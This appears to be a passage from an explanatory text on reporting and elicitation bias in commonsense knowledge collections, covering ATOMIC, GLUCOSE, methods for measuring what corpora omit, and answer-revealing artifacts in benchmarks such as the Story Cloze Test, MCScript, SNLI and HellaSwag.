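| oReact | How others feel | X pays Y a compliment | Y will feel flattered |

This produced about 877,000 if-then links. Other people checked a sample and accepted 86 percent of the answers overall, including 95 percent of those about how X feels but only 78 percent of those about what X is like. The lower rate is understandable, since it is hard to judge a person's character from a single compliment.

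The "xNeed" question is particularly good at eliciting steps that people leave out of stories. Hardly anyone telling a story about making coffee, for example, would mention the filter. A search of ConceptNet for ATOMIC's links found at most 7 percent of any type. Some of the others may be there in different words, and the two collections use different relations, but the gap is so large that ATOMIC's questions must have elicited a good deal of new material.

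Reporting bias still affects which events workers are asked about. The builders chose phrases that were common in text, so an event that people seldom write about, such as blinking, was unlikely to be included. Workers could mention it in an answer, but nobody would ask them what causes it or what follows from it.

GLUCOSE, a 2020 collection, applied the same idea to ROCStories. Workers read a story and completed partly written sentences to explain its events along ten dimensions, including causes, motives and emotions. In one story, a car turns in front of a boy named Gage on his bike. He swerves, falls off and skins his knee. The worker states what made Gage swerve, then rewrites this as a general rule about someone, their vehicle and something in its way. The project collected about 670,000 specific statements and general rules.

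GLUCOSE thus recovers some of the information that ROCStories excluded by keeping stories short and banning irrelevant details. The stories also provide details that an ATOMIC event leaves out, such as whether the person swerved to avoid a car or to show off. But workers explained only what the stories described, and those stories often involve something going wrong, so a collection like this will contain more about falling off a bike than about riding one home safely.

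### Models trained on the answers

Before large language models, programs used these collections as an extra source of knowledge. Speer and colleagues combined ConceptNet with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning based on the words that appear near it in text. The combined system answered 56.1 percent of a set of SAT-style analogy questions correctly, beating other systems based on word vectors and tying the best earlier result.

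A fixed collection has no answer for an event that isn't in it. Bosselut and colleagues addressed this in 2019 with COMET, an early GPT model trained on ATOMIC or ConceptNet. Given a new event and a relation such as xNeed, it generated an answer. Judges accepted its top answer 77.5 percent of the time for ATOMIC and 91.7 percent for ConceptNet. Its answers were usually plausible, but a plausible answer may be as vague as "X wanted to be nice," which would suit many events.

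For a while, training on human answers gave small models an advantage. In 2021, Hwang and colleagues found that a model trained on an expanded ATOMIC beat GPT-3 by about 12 points on this task. GPT-3 was over 400 times larger but saw only a few examples. Soon afterward, West and colleagues had GPT-3 write millions of ATOMIC-style links and trained a second model to filter out bad ones. The filtered collection was larger, more accurate and more varied than the human one.

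As of 2026, general-purpose models answer such questions without special training, and COMET is mainly of historical interest. These models can also do the judging, as in the norms for 786 concepts. Human answers are still needed to find out what people believe, because a collection written by a model is evidence only of what the model produces.

### Whose common sense

One of ATOMIC's answers is that a person who calls the police needs to dial 911. This is common knowledge in the United States but wrong in most other countries, so recording it as a fact about calling the police turns a local custom into a general rule.

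Feature norms have similar limits. Devereux and colleagues recruited native speakers of British English aged 18 to 40 and dropped 51 of McRae's 541 concepts as unsuitable for Britain, including the chickadee and the caribou. Kremer and Baroni's two groups lived in the same city but spoke different languages. Of the properties that at least ten German speakers listed for an object, 63 percent were also listed by at least ten Italian speakers. Of the properties that at least ten Italian speakers listed, 60 percent were also listed by at least ten German speakers. Two groups with the same language would also have differed somewhat by chance, but the study didn't make that comparison, so it is uncertain how much of the difference was due to language.

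Surveys across countries show larger differences. For a 2024 test called BLEnD, Myung and colleagues collected everyday knowledge about topics like food and holidays from people in 16 countries and regions, in 13 languages. GPT-4, the best model at the time, scored up to 57 points higher on some cultures than on others, and models generally did better on cultures with a large presence online. Newer models may have narrowed this gap, which a single answer key for all cultures would have hidden.

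People within the same culture also disagree. Whiting and Watts (2024) had 2,046 people rate samples from a pool of 4,407 claims, saying whether they agreed with each claim and whether they thought most others would. People agreed with each other most about plainly worded factual claims about the physical world. Few claims won agreement from nearly everyone, and age and gender did little to explain who had more common sense by this measure. If that holds more widely, recruiting a balanced mix of ages and genders won't be enough to settle what counts as common knowledge.

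Contributors may also offer stereotypes as common sense. In 2021, Mehrabi and colleagues examined statements about demographic groups in ConceptNet and in GenericsKB, a collection of general statements drawn from text. Both contained sweeping positive and negative claims about groups, and the claims were much more favorable to some groups than to others. Models that used ConceptNet showed similar problems. Removing the biased statements reduced the harm but also lowered the models' performance.

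Asking people to describe a group may encourage stereotypes. People asked to describe a turtle list what sets turtles apart, and people asked to describe lawyers or the members of a religion may do the same. They are unlikely to write that lawyers eat breakfast and worry about their children, though this is true of far more lawyers than any stereotype is. Having people from varied backgrounds judge each statement would expose some of the stereotypes, if the collector kept each judge's answer and country. A majority vote among people who share a stereotype would confirm it.

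## Measuring what a corpus leaves out

To measure what a corpus leaves out, a researcher compares it with a separate record of what is true or what happened. The researcher chooses facts or events to look for and finds out how common each one really is, then counts how often the corpus mentions them and checks a sample by hand for false matches. Finally, the researcher divides each item's mentions by its real frequency and estimates how far off the result could be.

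As in a pilot, the list used to measure a text's coverage has to come from outside the text. A list drawn from the text itself would include only what the writers mentioned, so coverage will seem very good whatever they leave out.

### Three kinds of crash

Gordon and Van Durme listed the number of web mentions of three kinds of crash alongside official US figures for 2006. The last column of the table gives the ratio of the two.

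| Vehicle | Web mentions | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,748,832 | 4,341,688 | 0.40 |
| Motorcycle | 269,158 | 101,474 | 2.65 |
| Airplane | 603,933 | 83 | 7,276 |

These figures aren't mention rates, which can't be above one. A figure of 0.40 doesn't mean that 40 percent of car crashes got a mention, because the web text also mentions fictional crashes and crashes in other years and countries, and thousands of people may write about the same crash.

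Only the ratios between the figures are meaningful, because the number of crashes that people could have written about is an unknown multiple of the number of US crashes in 2006. If that multiple is about the same for every vehicle, it cancels out of the ratios. On that assumption, a motorcycle crash got 6.6 times as many mentions as a car crash, and a plane crash got roughly 18,000 times as many.

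The number of plane crashes is the least reliable figure. A total of 83 for a whole year seems too low to include small private planes, whose crashes would turn up in the web search. If the right number were 1,500, a plane crash would get about 400 mentions, which is still 1,000 times as many as a car crash. But the definition of a crash inflates the count, because it covers any event that damaged the plane, and few people would call a dented wing a plane crash. The search also probably missed a larger share of the mentions of car crashes. Its terms included "car crash" and "car accident" but not pile-ups or people who drove into a tree, whereas most people use the words "plane crash" when a plane crashes.

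Plane crashes got about 88 times as many mentions per mile traveled as car crashes did, so a program that measured danger by counting mentions would rate flying as much more dangerous than driving. But according to official figures, cars crashed about 206 times as often per mile as planes.

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) applies the same method to shares instead of counts. It compares the share of news articles about each of 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with that cause's share of deaths. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of the deaths but got 7 percent of the coverage in three national outlets. In the New York Times, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was more than 18,000 times.

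The terrorism ratio is much less reliable than the homicide ratio because it rests on only 16 deaths. A similar year could easily have had 10 or 25, which would make the ratio about 29,000 or 12,000. The ratio also counts only American deaths, while the articles include coverage of terrorism in foreign conflicts, which in 2023 must have included the Hamas attack on Israel.

The reference can contain mistakes as well. The first version of the analysis counted drug overdoses both separately and as accidents. Removing the overlap lowered accidents from 9.5 to 7.8 percent of the deaths.

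### Deciding what counts as a mention

A keyword search can count irrelevant articles and miss some real mentions of a topic. In method notes also titled *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, Acisu (2025) explains that the search for strokes had to exclude articles about golf. Articles also had to use the keywords more than once, which often cut their number by half or more. This removed many obituaries, which name a cause of death without discussing it.

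That rule makes sense for measuring how much attention a disease gets in the news, but it is wrong for measuring omission, because an obituary that gives cancer as the cause of death does report a cancer death.

Checking a sample of matches by hand turns a raw count into an estimate, though often a rough one. Kamath and colleagues checked 100 web captions containing number words and found that only about 19 gave a count of something in the picture. They estimated that 1.7 percent of all the captions contain counting, but with a sample that small, the true figure could be from about 1.1 to 2.4 percent. Checking matches doesn't reveal the mentions that the search missed. Finding those requires reading a random sample of the texts that didn't match, which takes a long time when mentions are rare.

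Repeated text also inflates the counts. Gordon and Van Durme give the example of song lyrics, which appear on many web pages, and suggest counting only distinct references. Even correctly matched text may not state a fact. For example, their software extracted the claim that pigs may fly from the phrase "when pigs fly".

For very large corpora, researchers often use a shortcut. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) estimates how often a language model's training text states each fact in a test, and treats a fact as stated whenever its two names occur in the same sentence. By that rule, "He left France after his Paris restaurant failed" would count as a statement that Paris is the capital of France. The shortcut would probably work even less well for everyday facts, since "the customer refused to pay" would count as a statement that customers pay.

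Language models can now do some of the annotation. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), people tell a story from a set of pictures, and a model marks which events from a fixed list each person mentions. Under the instructions, paraphrases and events told out of order count, but invented events, such as the boy planning to sell the fish, do not. Because every listed event is part of the picture story, p is one, and the share of narrators who mention an event directly estimates its mention rate. Researchers using this method still have to compare some of the model's marks with those of human readers.

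### Following events one at a time

When an official list covers every event, a researcher can search the text for each one and measure the share that is mentioned. In *News Coverage of Older Drivers' Fatal Car Crashes*, Ichikawa, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) did this for Japan, where the police recorded 12,987 fatal crashes from 2016 to 2020. They counted each crash once, however many articles covered it. The newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun reported 45 percent of the crashes and Asahi Shimbun reported 22 percent.

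Yomiuri was more likely to report crashes that killed more people. When the driver at fault was between 30 and 69, it reported 35 percent of crashes that killed one person, 62 percent of those that killed two, and 82 percent of those that killed three or more.

One of the rates is impossibly high, at over 100 percent, because Yomiuri reported 69 fatal crashes in which a driver under 30 hit nothing and nobody else, while the police recorded only 46. Ichikawa and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the police count only deaths within 24 hours. However, 17 percent of the deaths within 30 days came after the first 24 hours, so including them would raise the police count to only about 55. The newspapers and the police probably also described some crashes differently.

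Mention rates can change over time. *Trends in local newspaper reporting of London cyclist fatalities 1992-2012* (Macmillan, Roberts and colleagues, 2016) matched articles in the London Evening Standard to police records. The newspaper covered 3 of 51 cyclists' deaths (6 percent) in 1992–94 and 31 of 40 (78 percent) in 2010–12, while the number of deaths stayed at around 15 a year. Coverage of motorcyclists' deaths showed no such lasting rise.

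The number of cycling trips in London had nearly doubled, so the risk per trip had fallen, but anyone counting the articles would have concluded that cycling had become far more dangerous. In Bristol and Cambridge, the local papers covered every cyclist's death throughout the periods studied. A mention rate from one city or decade is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

The matching was reliable. Two readers checked a sample of 70 deaths and agreed in 97 percent of cases on whether the newspaper had covered the death. Macmillan and colleagues also found newspaper reports of six deaths that were missing from the police data, so even official lists can have gaps.

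### The missing seat belt

Everyday activities such as baths and bus rides have no official records to compare stories with. For the ten activities in InScript, Modi and colleagues listed event types, and students marked which ones each story mentioned. The lists average 19.2 event types, from 14 for planting a tree to 29 for taking a flight. The average story mentions 10.1 event types, or about 53 percent of the average list.

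This figure could overstate the mention rate because the lists aren't independent of the stories. Modi and colleagues looked at some of the stories before writing the lists, later added event types that they expected to find in at least five stories, and dropped rarer ones such as airing the bathroom, so the lists also lack steps that nearly everyone left out. The figure could also be too low, because some listed steps are optional. A writer who doesn't mention bubble bath may not have used any.

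The marking also involved judgment. When four students marked the same 30 stories, their agreement on events was 0.64, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They often found it hard to decide whether an event was central to the activity or only loosely related to it.

The clearest evidence of omission is that more than a third of the people who wrote about a flight mentioned fastening a seat belt, but nobody mentioned unfastening one. This comparison doesn't require statistics on air travel, because every passenger who fastens a belt also has to unfasten it. Other pairs of steps, such as turning the water on and off, allow the same comparison. If both steps always happen, the ratio of their counts is the ratio of their mention rates.

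Finding no mentions doesn't prove that the mention rate is zero. Modi and colleagues kept 86 flight stories. If each writer independently mentions unfastening with probability m, the chance that all 86 leave it out is (1 − m)⁸⁶. This falls to 5 percent when m is about 3.4 percent, so that is the 95 percent upper bound on the mention rate. Dividing three by the number of stories gives a quick approximation of this bound.

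If 29 of the 86 writers mentioned fastening the belt, the mention rate for fastening is between about 25 and 44 percent. Even the low end of that range is seven times the upper bound for unfastening.

More stories would lower the upper bound but would not remove the bias. If none of 1,000 stories mentioned unfastening, the upper bound would be 0.3 percent. Suppose instead that the true rate of mention is 1 percent. There would then be a 42 percent chance that none of 86 stories mentions unfastening. In 10,000 stories, about 100 would mention it and more than 3,300 would mention fastening. The larger collection would show that passengers unfasten their belts, but judging by its counts, they would still seem to fasten them over 30 times as often.

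For an event that doesn't always happen, such as a baby crying on the plane, the same bound applies to p × m, not to m alone.

### What to compare the text with

Official statistics are usually the best reference where they exist, but for everyday things researchers often ask people instead. For *The World of an Octopus*, workers rated how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colors, on a scale from one to five. The researchers rejected any batch of ratings that made spinach less than half green, then converted the rest into percentages. Lemons came out only 73 percent yellow, perhaps because low ratings for several other colors add up.

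Ratings are most trustworthy for things that people see for themselves, because ratings of things they mostly read about may repeat the bias in the text. *Medicine in the Popular Press* describes a study by Combs and Slovic in which people's estimates of the causes of death correlated strongly with print coverage but not with mortality statistics. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death* found that people in Britain underestimated avoidable deaths from cancer and cardiovascular disease and overestimated those from injuries and infectious disease. Using such estimates as a reference would make newspapers look more accurate than they are.

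Feature norms are a poor reference for measuring what a corpus leaves out, because the people who list the features omit many true ones. *COMPS* (2022) points out that in the norms collected by Devereux and colleagues, people listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals. Researchers who treated unlisted properties as false would have marked a language model wrong for saying that the other 146 can breathe.

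Small samples add to the problem. Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, note that many sets of norms have about 30 people per object. With 30 people, a property that nobody lists could still have a mention rate of up to 9.5 percent. Using pictures instead of words can also introduce irrelevant properties. For example, people shown a picture of a basket overflowing with toys mostly described the toys.

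Checking every property against every object fills many of the gaps but can also add false properties. In *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*, objects had about 20 properties each when people listed them and about 700 after language models had checked the rest. At face value, these figures mean that people list about 3 percent of the properties that apply. But the human judges who set the standard for the models had to accept anything that is sometimes true, such as that dogs are brown. Small error rates also matter when there are 8,200 properties to check. If the models wrongly accepted 2 percent of the roughly 7,500 that don't apply to an object, they would add 150 false properties.

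Images show details that people wouldn't think to mention, but someone has to turn those details into data. The color study used ratings partly because lighting changes the colors in a photograph. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) used labels that people had attached to objects in photographs. The color rankings from these labels had an average correlation of 0.64 with the rankings from the ratings, where 1 means the same order, compared with 0.33 for the rankings from Wikipedia.

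The labels have a reporting bias too, since people labeled colors less often for objects with one typical color. Other errors came from ambiguous words. Most of the mice in the photographs were computer mice, which are usually black, while the raters thought of white and gray animals. In Wikipedia, the most common color for a penguin was blue, because the blue penguin is a species with its own article.

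Video can show what written instructions omit. *Predicting Implicit Arguments in Procedural Video Instructions* (2025) describes a dataset that marks ingredients left unstated in cooking instructions. For example, "Add spices and onions" omits the food they are added to. However, the annotators ignored tools and utensils, such as pans, and added a missing ingredient only if it had appeared in an earlier step.

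People leave unmemorable steps out of lists of script steps, just as they do in stories. Modi and colleagues write that scripts describe the events that stand out in people's minds, not every necessary step. If the stories and the list both leave out unfastening the seat belt, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

Researchers can also measure omission by searching ordinary text for facts that volunteers wrote down. *Stereotypical gender actions can be extracted from Web text* (2025) searched much older text for 267,364 phrases from Open Mind Common Sense. It found 54 percent of them in a large collection of British web pages and 51 percent in a collection of Twitter posts. These percentages are only a rough measure of omission, because some of the missing facts are probably worded differently in the text, and finding a phrase doesn't mean that the text states the fact.

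### Comparing many items at once

When there are dozens of items, a single rank correlation is easier to report than dozens of ratios. It measures how closely two sources agree on the order of the items. It is 1 for the same order, around 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. Spearman's version is the most common, but Kendall's is less affected by a few badly misplaced items.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart two sets of shares are. In its usual form, it ranges from 0, when the shares are identical, to 1, when no category appears in both sets.

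In an invented example, an object is yellow 90 percent of the time, green 9 percent and brown 1 percent, but the text describes it as these colors 40, 35 and 25 percent of the time. The rank correlation is 1 because the colors are in the same order in both distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.23 bits because the text greatly understates yellow.

Rank correlation is better when the order of items in the reference is more reliable than their exact values, as with ratings. Divergence is better when both sources give reliable shares for the same set of items. A researcher can estimate a margin of error for either measure by recalculating it on many random resamples of the texts. Resampling whole writers is safer than resampling single stories, because stories by the same person tend to be alike.

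The choice of measure can change the conclusion. *The World of an Octopus* compared its color ratings with the colors named in Google's collection of books. The average rank correlation was about the same for objects with one typical color, such as carrots (0.42), and objects that come in any color, such as cars (0.44). But the divergence was 0.27 for the first group and 0.15 for the second, so each color's share was further from the ratings for objects with one typical color. Writers also named a color less often for these objects, in 5.6 percent of mentions compared with 20.3 percent for the second group.

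A single number also doesn't show which items get too much or too little attention. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* reports a rank correlation of −0.02 between the number of deaths from each cause in the United States and the media attention it got. Tobacco caused nearly 16 percent of deaths but got the least attention, while motor vehicles caused less than 1 percent and got the second most. A corpus builder needs the ratio for each item to find gaps like these.

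## Test questions that give away their answers

Elicitation bias affects tests as well as corpora. Most tests of commonsense knowledge are multiple choice, so someone has to write wrong answers as well as right ones. Writing a sentence that is sensible but wrong is an odd task, and people tend to word these sentences differently from right answers. A model can then learn to spot the wrong answers by their wording, without any knowledge of the situation.

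### Endings written to be wrong

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in the Story Cloze Test. Each item gives the first four sentences of a story and two endings, and the task is to pick the ending that fits. In one item, Karen goes to a concert with her new college roommate, and the show is exhilarating. The right ending is "Karen became good friends with her roommate" and the wrong one is "Karen hated her roommate".

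To make the test, Mostafazadeh and colleagues removed the last sentence from 13,500 of the ROCStories and paid Mechanical Turk workers 10 cents per story to write a right ending and a wrong one. Each ending had to include a character from the story and be realistic on its own. Three other workers rated each story with each ending, and the researchers kept only the 3,742 cases in which all the ratings came out as intended. They set aside half of these for validation (adjusting a model before its final test) and half for the test itself.

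These precautions ruled out some shortcuts. The same person wrote both endings, so a model couldn't succeed by telling two writers apart. Simple methods, such as choosing the ending that shared more words with the story or matched its mood, did about as well as guessing. The best of the original models reached 58.5 percent. People scored 100 percent, partly because the researchers had removed every case that raters disagreed about.

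Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, then trained a simple classifier on the endings alone. They compared original endings, which people wrote for their own stories, with right endings written for someone else's story and wrong endings written to spoil someone else's story. The classifier used each ending's length, its sequences of one to five words, and its four-character sequences. In the word sequences, the researchers replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with grammatical labels, so that the classifier would rely more on a sentence's form than on its topic.

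| Endings compared | Accuracy without the story |
|---|---|
| Right and wrong | 64.5% |
| Original and right | 68.5% |
| Original and wrong | 75.6% |

Guessing would score 50 percent on each comparison. The original endings averaged 11 words, the right ones 8.75 and the wrong ones 8.47. The original endings also had more exclamation marks. The 68.5 percent figure matters to anyone who collects stories, because both groups of writers were trying to finish a story sensibly. Finishing a stranger's story is evidently different enough from finishing one's own to affect the style.

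Right endings used "and", adjectives and infinitives more often, while wrong endings more often began with a name and ended with a noun. No single cue is reliable, since the wrong ending "Karen hated her roommate" and the right ending to the same story both begin with a name and end with a noun. The classifier worked by adding up many weak cues.

On the actual test, where the classifier could compare the two endings of a pair, it scored 72.4 percent, only 2.3 points below the best result at the time. When Schwartz and colleagues added a language model that did use the story, the score rose to 75.2 percent, a new record.

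The classifier learned from the validation items because ROCStories contains no wrong endings. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (2018) also reports higher scores for models trained on the 1,871 validation items than for models trained on 98,161 complete stories. Style cues may explain part of that advantage, but the validation items are also the only training examples of wrong endings.

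### A second set of endings

In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) looked for what gave the answers away and rebuilt the test. They found that wrong endings contained more negation and mentioned pizza more often than right ones. They suggest that workers who needed to replace an object in the right ending quickly thought of a common item such as pizza.

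Right endings were also slightly longer and more positive in tone, and neither difference was likely to be due to chance. But a classifier that used only length, tone and sentence complexity scored 50.3 percent, while one that used word sequences scored 69.7 percent. Comparing averages is therefore a poor way to check a test, because it can flag harmless differences and miss the word sequences that give away the answers.

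For the new version, Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 more stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings. In one, a worker wrote both endings as before, but had to keep them on the same subject, in a similar tone and within two words of each other in length. In the other, a worker changed the story's original last sentence so that the story stopped making sense. The new sentence had to be within three words of the original's length, and the worker could not simply add "not".

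The second method uses original and wrong endings, the combination that Schwartz and colleagues found easiest to tell apart. But a worker who edits a sentence keeps much of its wording, and this method did slightly better, with an endings-only classifier scoring 69.5 percent on its items and 70.9 percent on those from the first method. Sharma and colleagues chose the edited endings and again kept only stories on which three raters agreed, which left 1,571 items each for validation and testing.

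| Test taker | Uses the story | Original test | Rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings-only classifier | No | 71.5% | 64.4% |
| Best earlier model | Yes | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| People | Yes | 100% | 100% |

The new endings are better, but they still give away many answers. The classifier's score hardly fell until raters had checked the items, so the new instructions may account for only part of the improvement. The best earlier model's score fell by nearly 17 points, to below that of a classifier that ignored the story. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model had learned the biases in the original endings.

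### How to run a partial-input test

The endings-only classifier is a partial-input test, in which a model gets only part of each item. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. The tester chooses which part to keep, removes the rest from both the training and test items, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced training items, and scores it on the reduced test. If answering requires the missing part, the model should do no better than chance.

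A model can beat chance by luck, so the tester needs a threshold. On n two-choice items, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n). For the 1,871 items in the original Story Cloze test set, that is 1.16 percentage points. About 95 percent of guessers will score within 2.3 points (1.96 standard deviations) of 50 percent, or between 893 and 978 correct answers. The score of 72.4 percent is 19 standard deviations above chance.

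With 100 two-choice items, the band extends 9.8 points either side of 50 percent, so a score of 58 percent wouldn't be convincing evidence of a problem. For four-choice items, chance is 25 percent and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75 / n). The tester should also check whether one position or label is right more often than the others. Always choosing the first ending in the Story Cloze Test scores 51.3 percent, which is inside the band for that test.

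The threshold shows whether there is a leak, and a second calculation roughly estimates its size. If a model can identify the answer to a share s of the items and guesses the rest, it will score s + (1 − s)/2. A score of 72.4 percent implies that s is about 45 percent, and the score of 64.4 percent on the rebuilt test implies that s is about 29 percent. On this measure, Sharma and colleagues removed roughly a third of the leak.

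A small collection can look cleaner than it is, because a classifier has less to learn from. Schwartz and colleagues also tried their classifier on COPA, a 2011 test with items such as whether someone put a plate in the sink because they had finished eating or because they had skipped dinner. COPA's writers had instructions to be brief and avoid names and slang. The classifier scored only 53.2 percent, which suggests that simple instructions can help. But Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the low score may be partly due to COPA's small size of 1,000 items.

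### Questions written without the story

A test can also fail because its questions don't depend on the story. For *MCScript*, Ostermann, Modi and colleagues (2018) wanted questions that required script knowledge to answer. They used about 2,100 stories about 110 everyday activities, which workers wrote as if explaining the activity to a child. They tried three ways of collecting questions about these stories.

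When question writers could see the story, they asked about things it stated. Next, the researchers reused questions that people had written about another story on the same activity. More of these required inference, but most made no sense with the new story. For the final collection, the writers saw only a description of the activity, such as planting a tree. They imagined they had told a child a story about it and wanted to check that the child understood.

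Other workers then matched each question with a real story, said whether the answer was in the text or had to come from common knowledge, and wrote a right and a wrong answer. The finished test has 13,939 questions, of which 27.4 percent require common knowledge.

Because the question writers hadn't seen the stories, many of their questions have the same answer for any story. The answer to "Where did they wash their hair?" is almost always "in the shower". A person who answers this without the story is using common sense, but a model can memorize such answers from the training questions. A neural model scored 75.2 percent on the questions that needed common knowledge and 70.9 percent on those with answers in the text, and Ostermann and colleagues attributed the difference to memorization.

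Other questions, such as whether planting a tree would have been easier with help, needed common sense but not knowledge of a script. Ostermann, Roth and Pinkal (2019), in *MCScript2.0*, examined 50 questions that a simple classifier had got wrong and found that script knowledge was only marginally relevant to more than 90 percent of them.

They then changed how they collected questions. They selected every fourth sentence in a story, provided it was fairly short and mentioned at least two people or things, and had workers write questions about particular phrases in it. They hid the sentence from the people who wrote the answers and from the models. In a story about baking a cake, one question is when the bakers put the pan in the oven, and the choices are after mixing the batter and after eating the cake.

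Hiding a sentence creates the kind of gap that storytellers normally leave. Half of the 19,821 questions in the new test require script knowledge. The researchers also changed how they chose the wrong answers. For each question, up to five workers each wrote a wrong answer, and a program picked the one that a simple classifier was most likely to accept as correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each test.

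| Test taker | MCScript: all | MCScript: script knowledge | MCScript2.0: all | MCScript2.0: script knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 79 | 76 | 61 | 56 |
| Attentive reader | 72 | 75 | 65 | 63 |
| TriAN | 80 | 79 | 72 | 67 |
| People | 98 | – | 97 | – |

The simple classifier relies on the lengths of the texts, the words they share and patterns of wording. On the first test it nearly matched TriAN, a neural model that also used facts from ConceptNet. Its 18-point drop on the second test is not very informative, because the researchers had selected that test's incorrect options to make the classifier choose them.

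TriAN's drop is better evidence. The model lost 8 points overall and 12 on the questions that require script knowledge. By going back to the old way of choosing answers, the researchers found that the new wrong answers accounted for about two-thirds of the overall drop and the new questions for a third.

The hidden sentences are limited to things a writer chose to mention. None of the InScript writers mentioned unfastening a seat belt, so hiding sentences from their stories would never produce a question about it. MCScript2.0 therefore tests whether a model can fill in events that one writer might have left out, but not events that every writer left out.

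### The same problem in other tests

Tests of inference have a similar weakness. The task is to decide whether a hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given a premise. For SNLI, a collection of 570,000 premise-hypothesis pairs, workers used a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier that never saw the caption. It labeled 67 percent of the hypotheses correctly, compared with 34 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a collection with more varied premises, it scored about 53 percent.

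Workers often used words like "nobody" to make a hypothesis false and added a purpose to make it possible but not certain. Some cues may come from an example in the instructions that described two dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors". The words "animals" and "outdoors" both became strong signs of a true hypothesis.

Parmar and colleagues found that such copying from instructions is common and can narrow what a model learns. When they trained a small model only on items with the wording favored in the instructions, it averaged 55.9 out of 100 on test items with that wording and 42.2 on the rest. A larger model, which they trained on one fewer test, averaged 54.5 and 50.0.

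Individual writers leave patterns too. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) found that five people wrote about 70 percent of CommonsenseQA, a crowdsourced test based on ConceptNet, and that a model could easily recognize their work. The researchers also trained models on some writers' questions and tested them on other writers' questions. On OpenBookQA, a science test written by 84 people, models scored 12 to 23 points lower on questions by groups of writers they had not been trained on than on a random selection of questions.

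For CommonsenseQA, the results on questions from new writers were mixed. But adding some of a prolific writer's questions to the training data raised accuracy on that writer's other questions by 10 to 20 points, so those questions weren't simply harder than the rest. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test questions. This would also have been worth doing for the Story Cloze Test, since one worker wrote 1,461 of the 13,500 pairs of endings.

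### What the results prove

If a model can answer without the story, the test contains a cue, but other models may not have relied on that cue when they had the whole story. Gururangan and colleagues argued that they did, because a leading model correctly answered 93.4 percent of the SNLI items that the classifier had got right without seeing the captions, and only 72.7 percent of the others. But items without an obvious cue may also be harder in other ways.

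Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this more directly. They took items likely to contain cues and edited the premise so that the right answer changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" was false when the caption put her in a green field and true when they moved her to the Sahara. A model that relied entirely on cues in the hypothesis would have given the old answer and got every edited item wrong.

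The model they tested was trained on ordinary SNLI data, which contains the cues, but it got about 73 percent of the edited SNLI items right, so it must have been using the premise. The cues may still have caused some of its errors, since it had scored 91 percent on the normal test. It did worst on items whose answer changed from possibly true to definitely true, getting only 42 percent right.

Passing a partial-input test doesn't prove that the data are clean. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset in which they added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A with B meant "true", A with D meant "possible", and C with B meant "false". Neither word reveals the answer alone, so a model given only the premise or only the hypothesis has to guess. With both, it can get every item right by matching the code words, without understanding any of the items.

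SNLI itself contains a milder case. A model that saw the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise scored 74.6 percent, up from 70.1 percent without the noun. For example, the noun "camera" helped the model correctly label "The young boy is crying" as false. The model had presumably learned that captions that mention cameras tend to describe smiling children. This may be a fair guess about the world, but it isn't the reasoning the test is supposed to measure.

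### Better wrong answers

In principle, the best remedy is to use the same answers as right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others, so that a model that sees only the answers can't tell which are right. Social IQa, a 2019 test about social situations, does this with some of its wrong answers, which workers wrote as right answers to a different question about the same event.

A borrowed answer may happen to be right, or it may be so unsuitable that it is easy to reject, such as a feeling offered as the reply to "What did she do next?" Most of the borrowed questions in MCScript's second pilot made no sense, so a collector who borrows answers should expect to discard many of them.

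Another remedy is adversarial filtering, the method used to choose MCScript2.0's wrong answers. The algorithm starts with a random wrong answer for each question and trains a classifier on part of the data. In the rest of the data, it replaces each wrong answer with the candidate that the classifier is most likely to mistake for a correct one. It repeats this with new random splits until few answers change.

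SWAG, a 2018 test about what happens next in a scene, used this method on wrong endings written by a language model. BERT, a stronger model than those in the filter, soon solved it. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) describes how the developers then built HellaSwag with BERT in the filter and a newer model to write the endings. The best models did poorly again, but only for a while. Filtering makes a test hard for the classifiers in the filter, but later models may still pass it without common sense.

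Adversarial filtering can also fill a test with nonsense. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash check all 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions, and people checked a sample of its judgments. Gemini flagged utterly implausible wrong endings in 85 percent of the questions, including advice to improve the color of a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". About 69 percent of the questions had grammar or spelling errors in a wrong ending, compared with 24 percent in the right one. An ending like the vinyl one may have fooled the filter in 2019, but a modern model can reject it without using any knowledge of cars.

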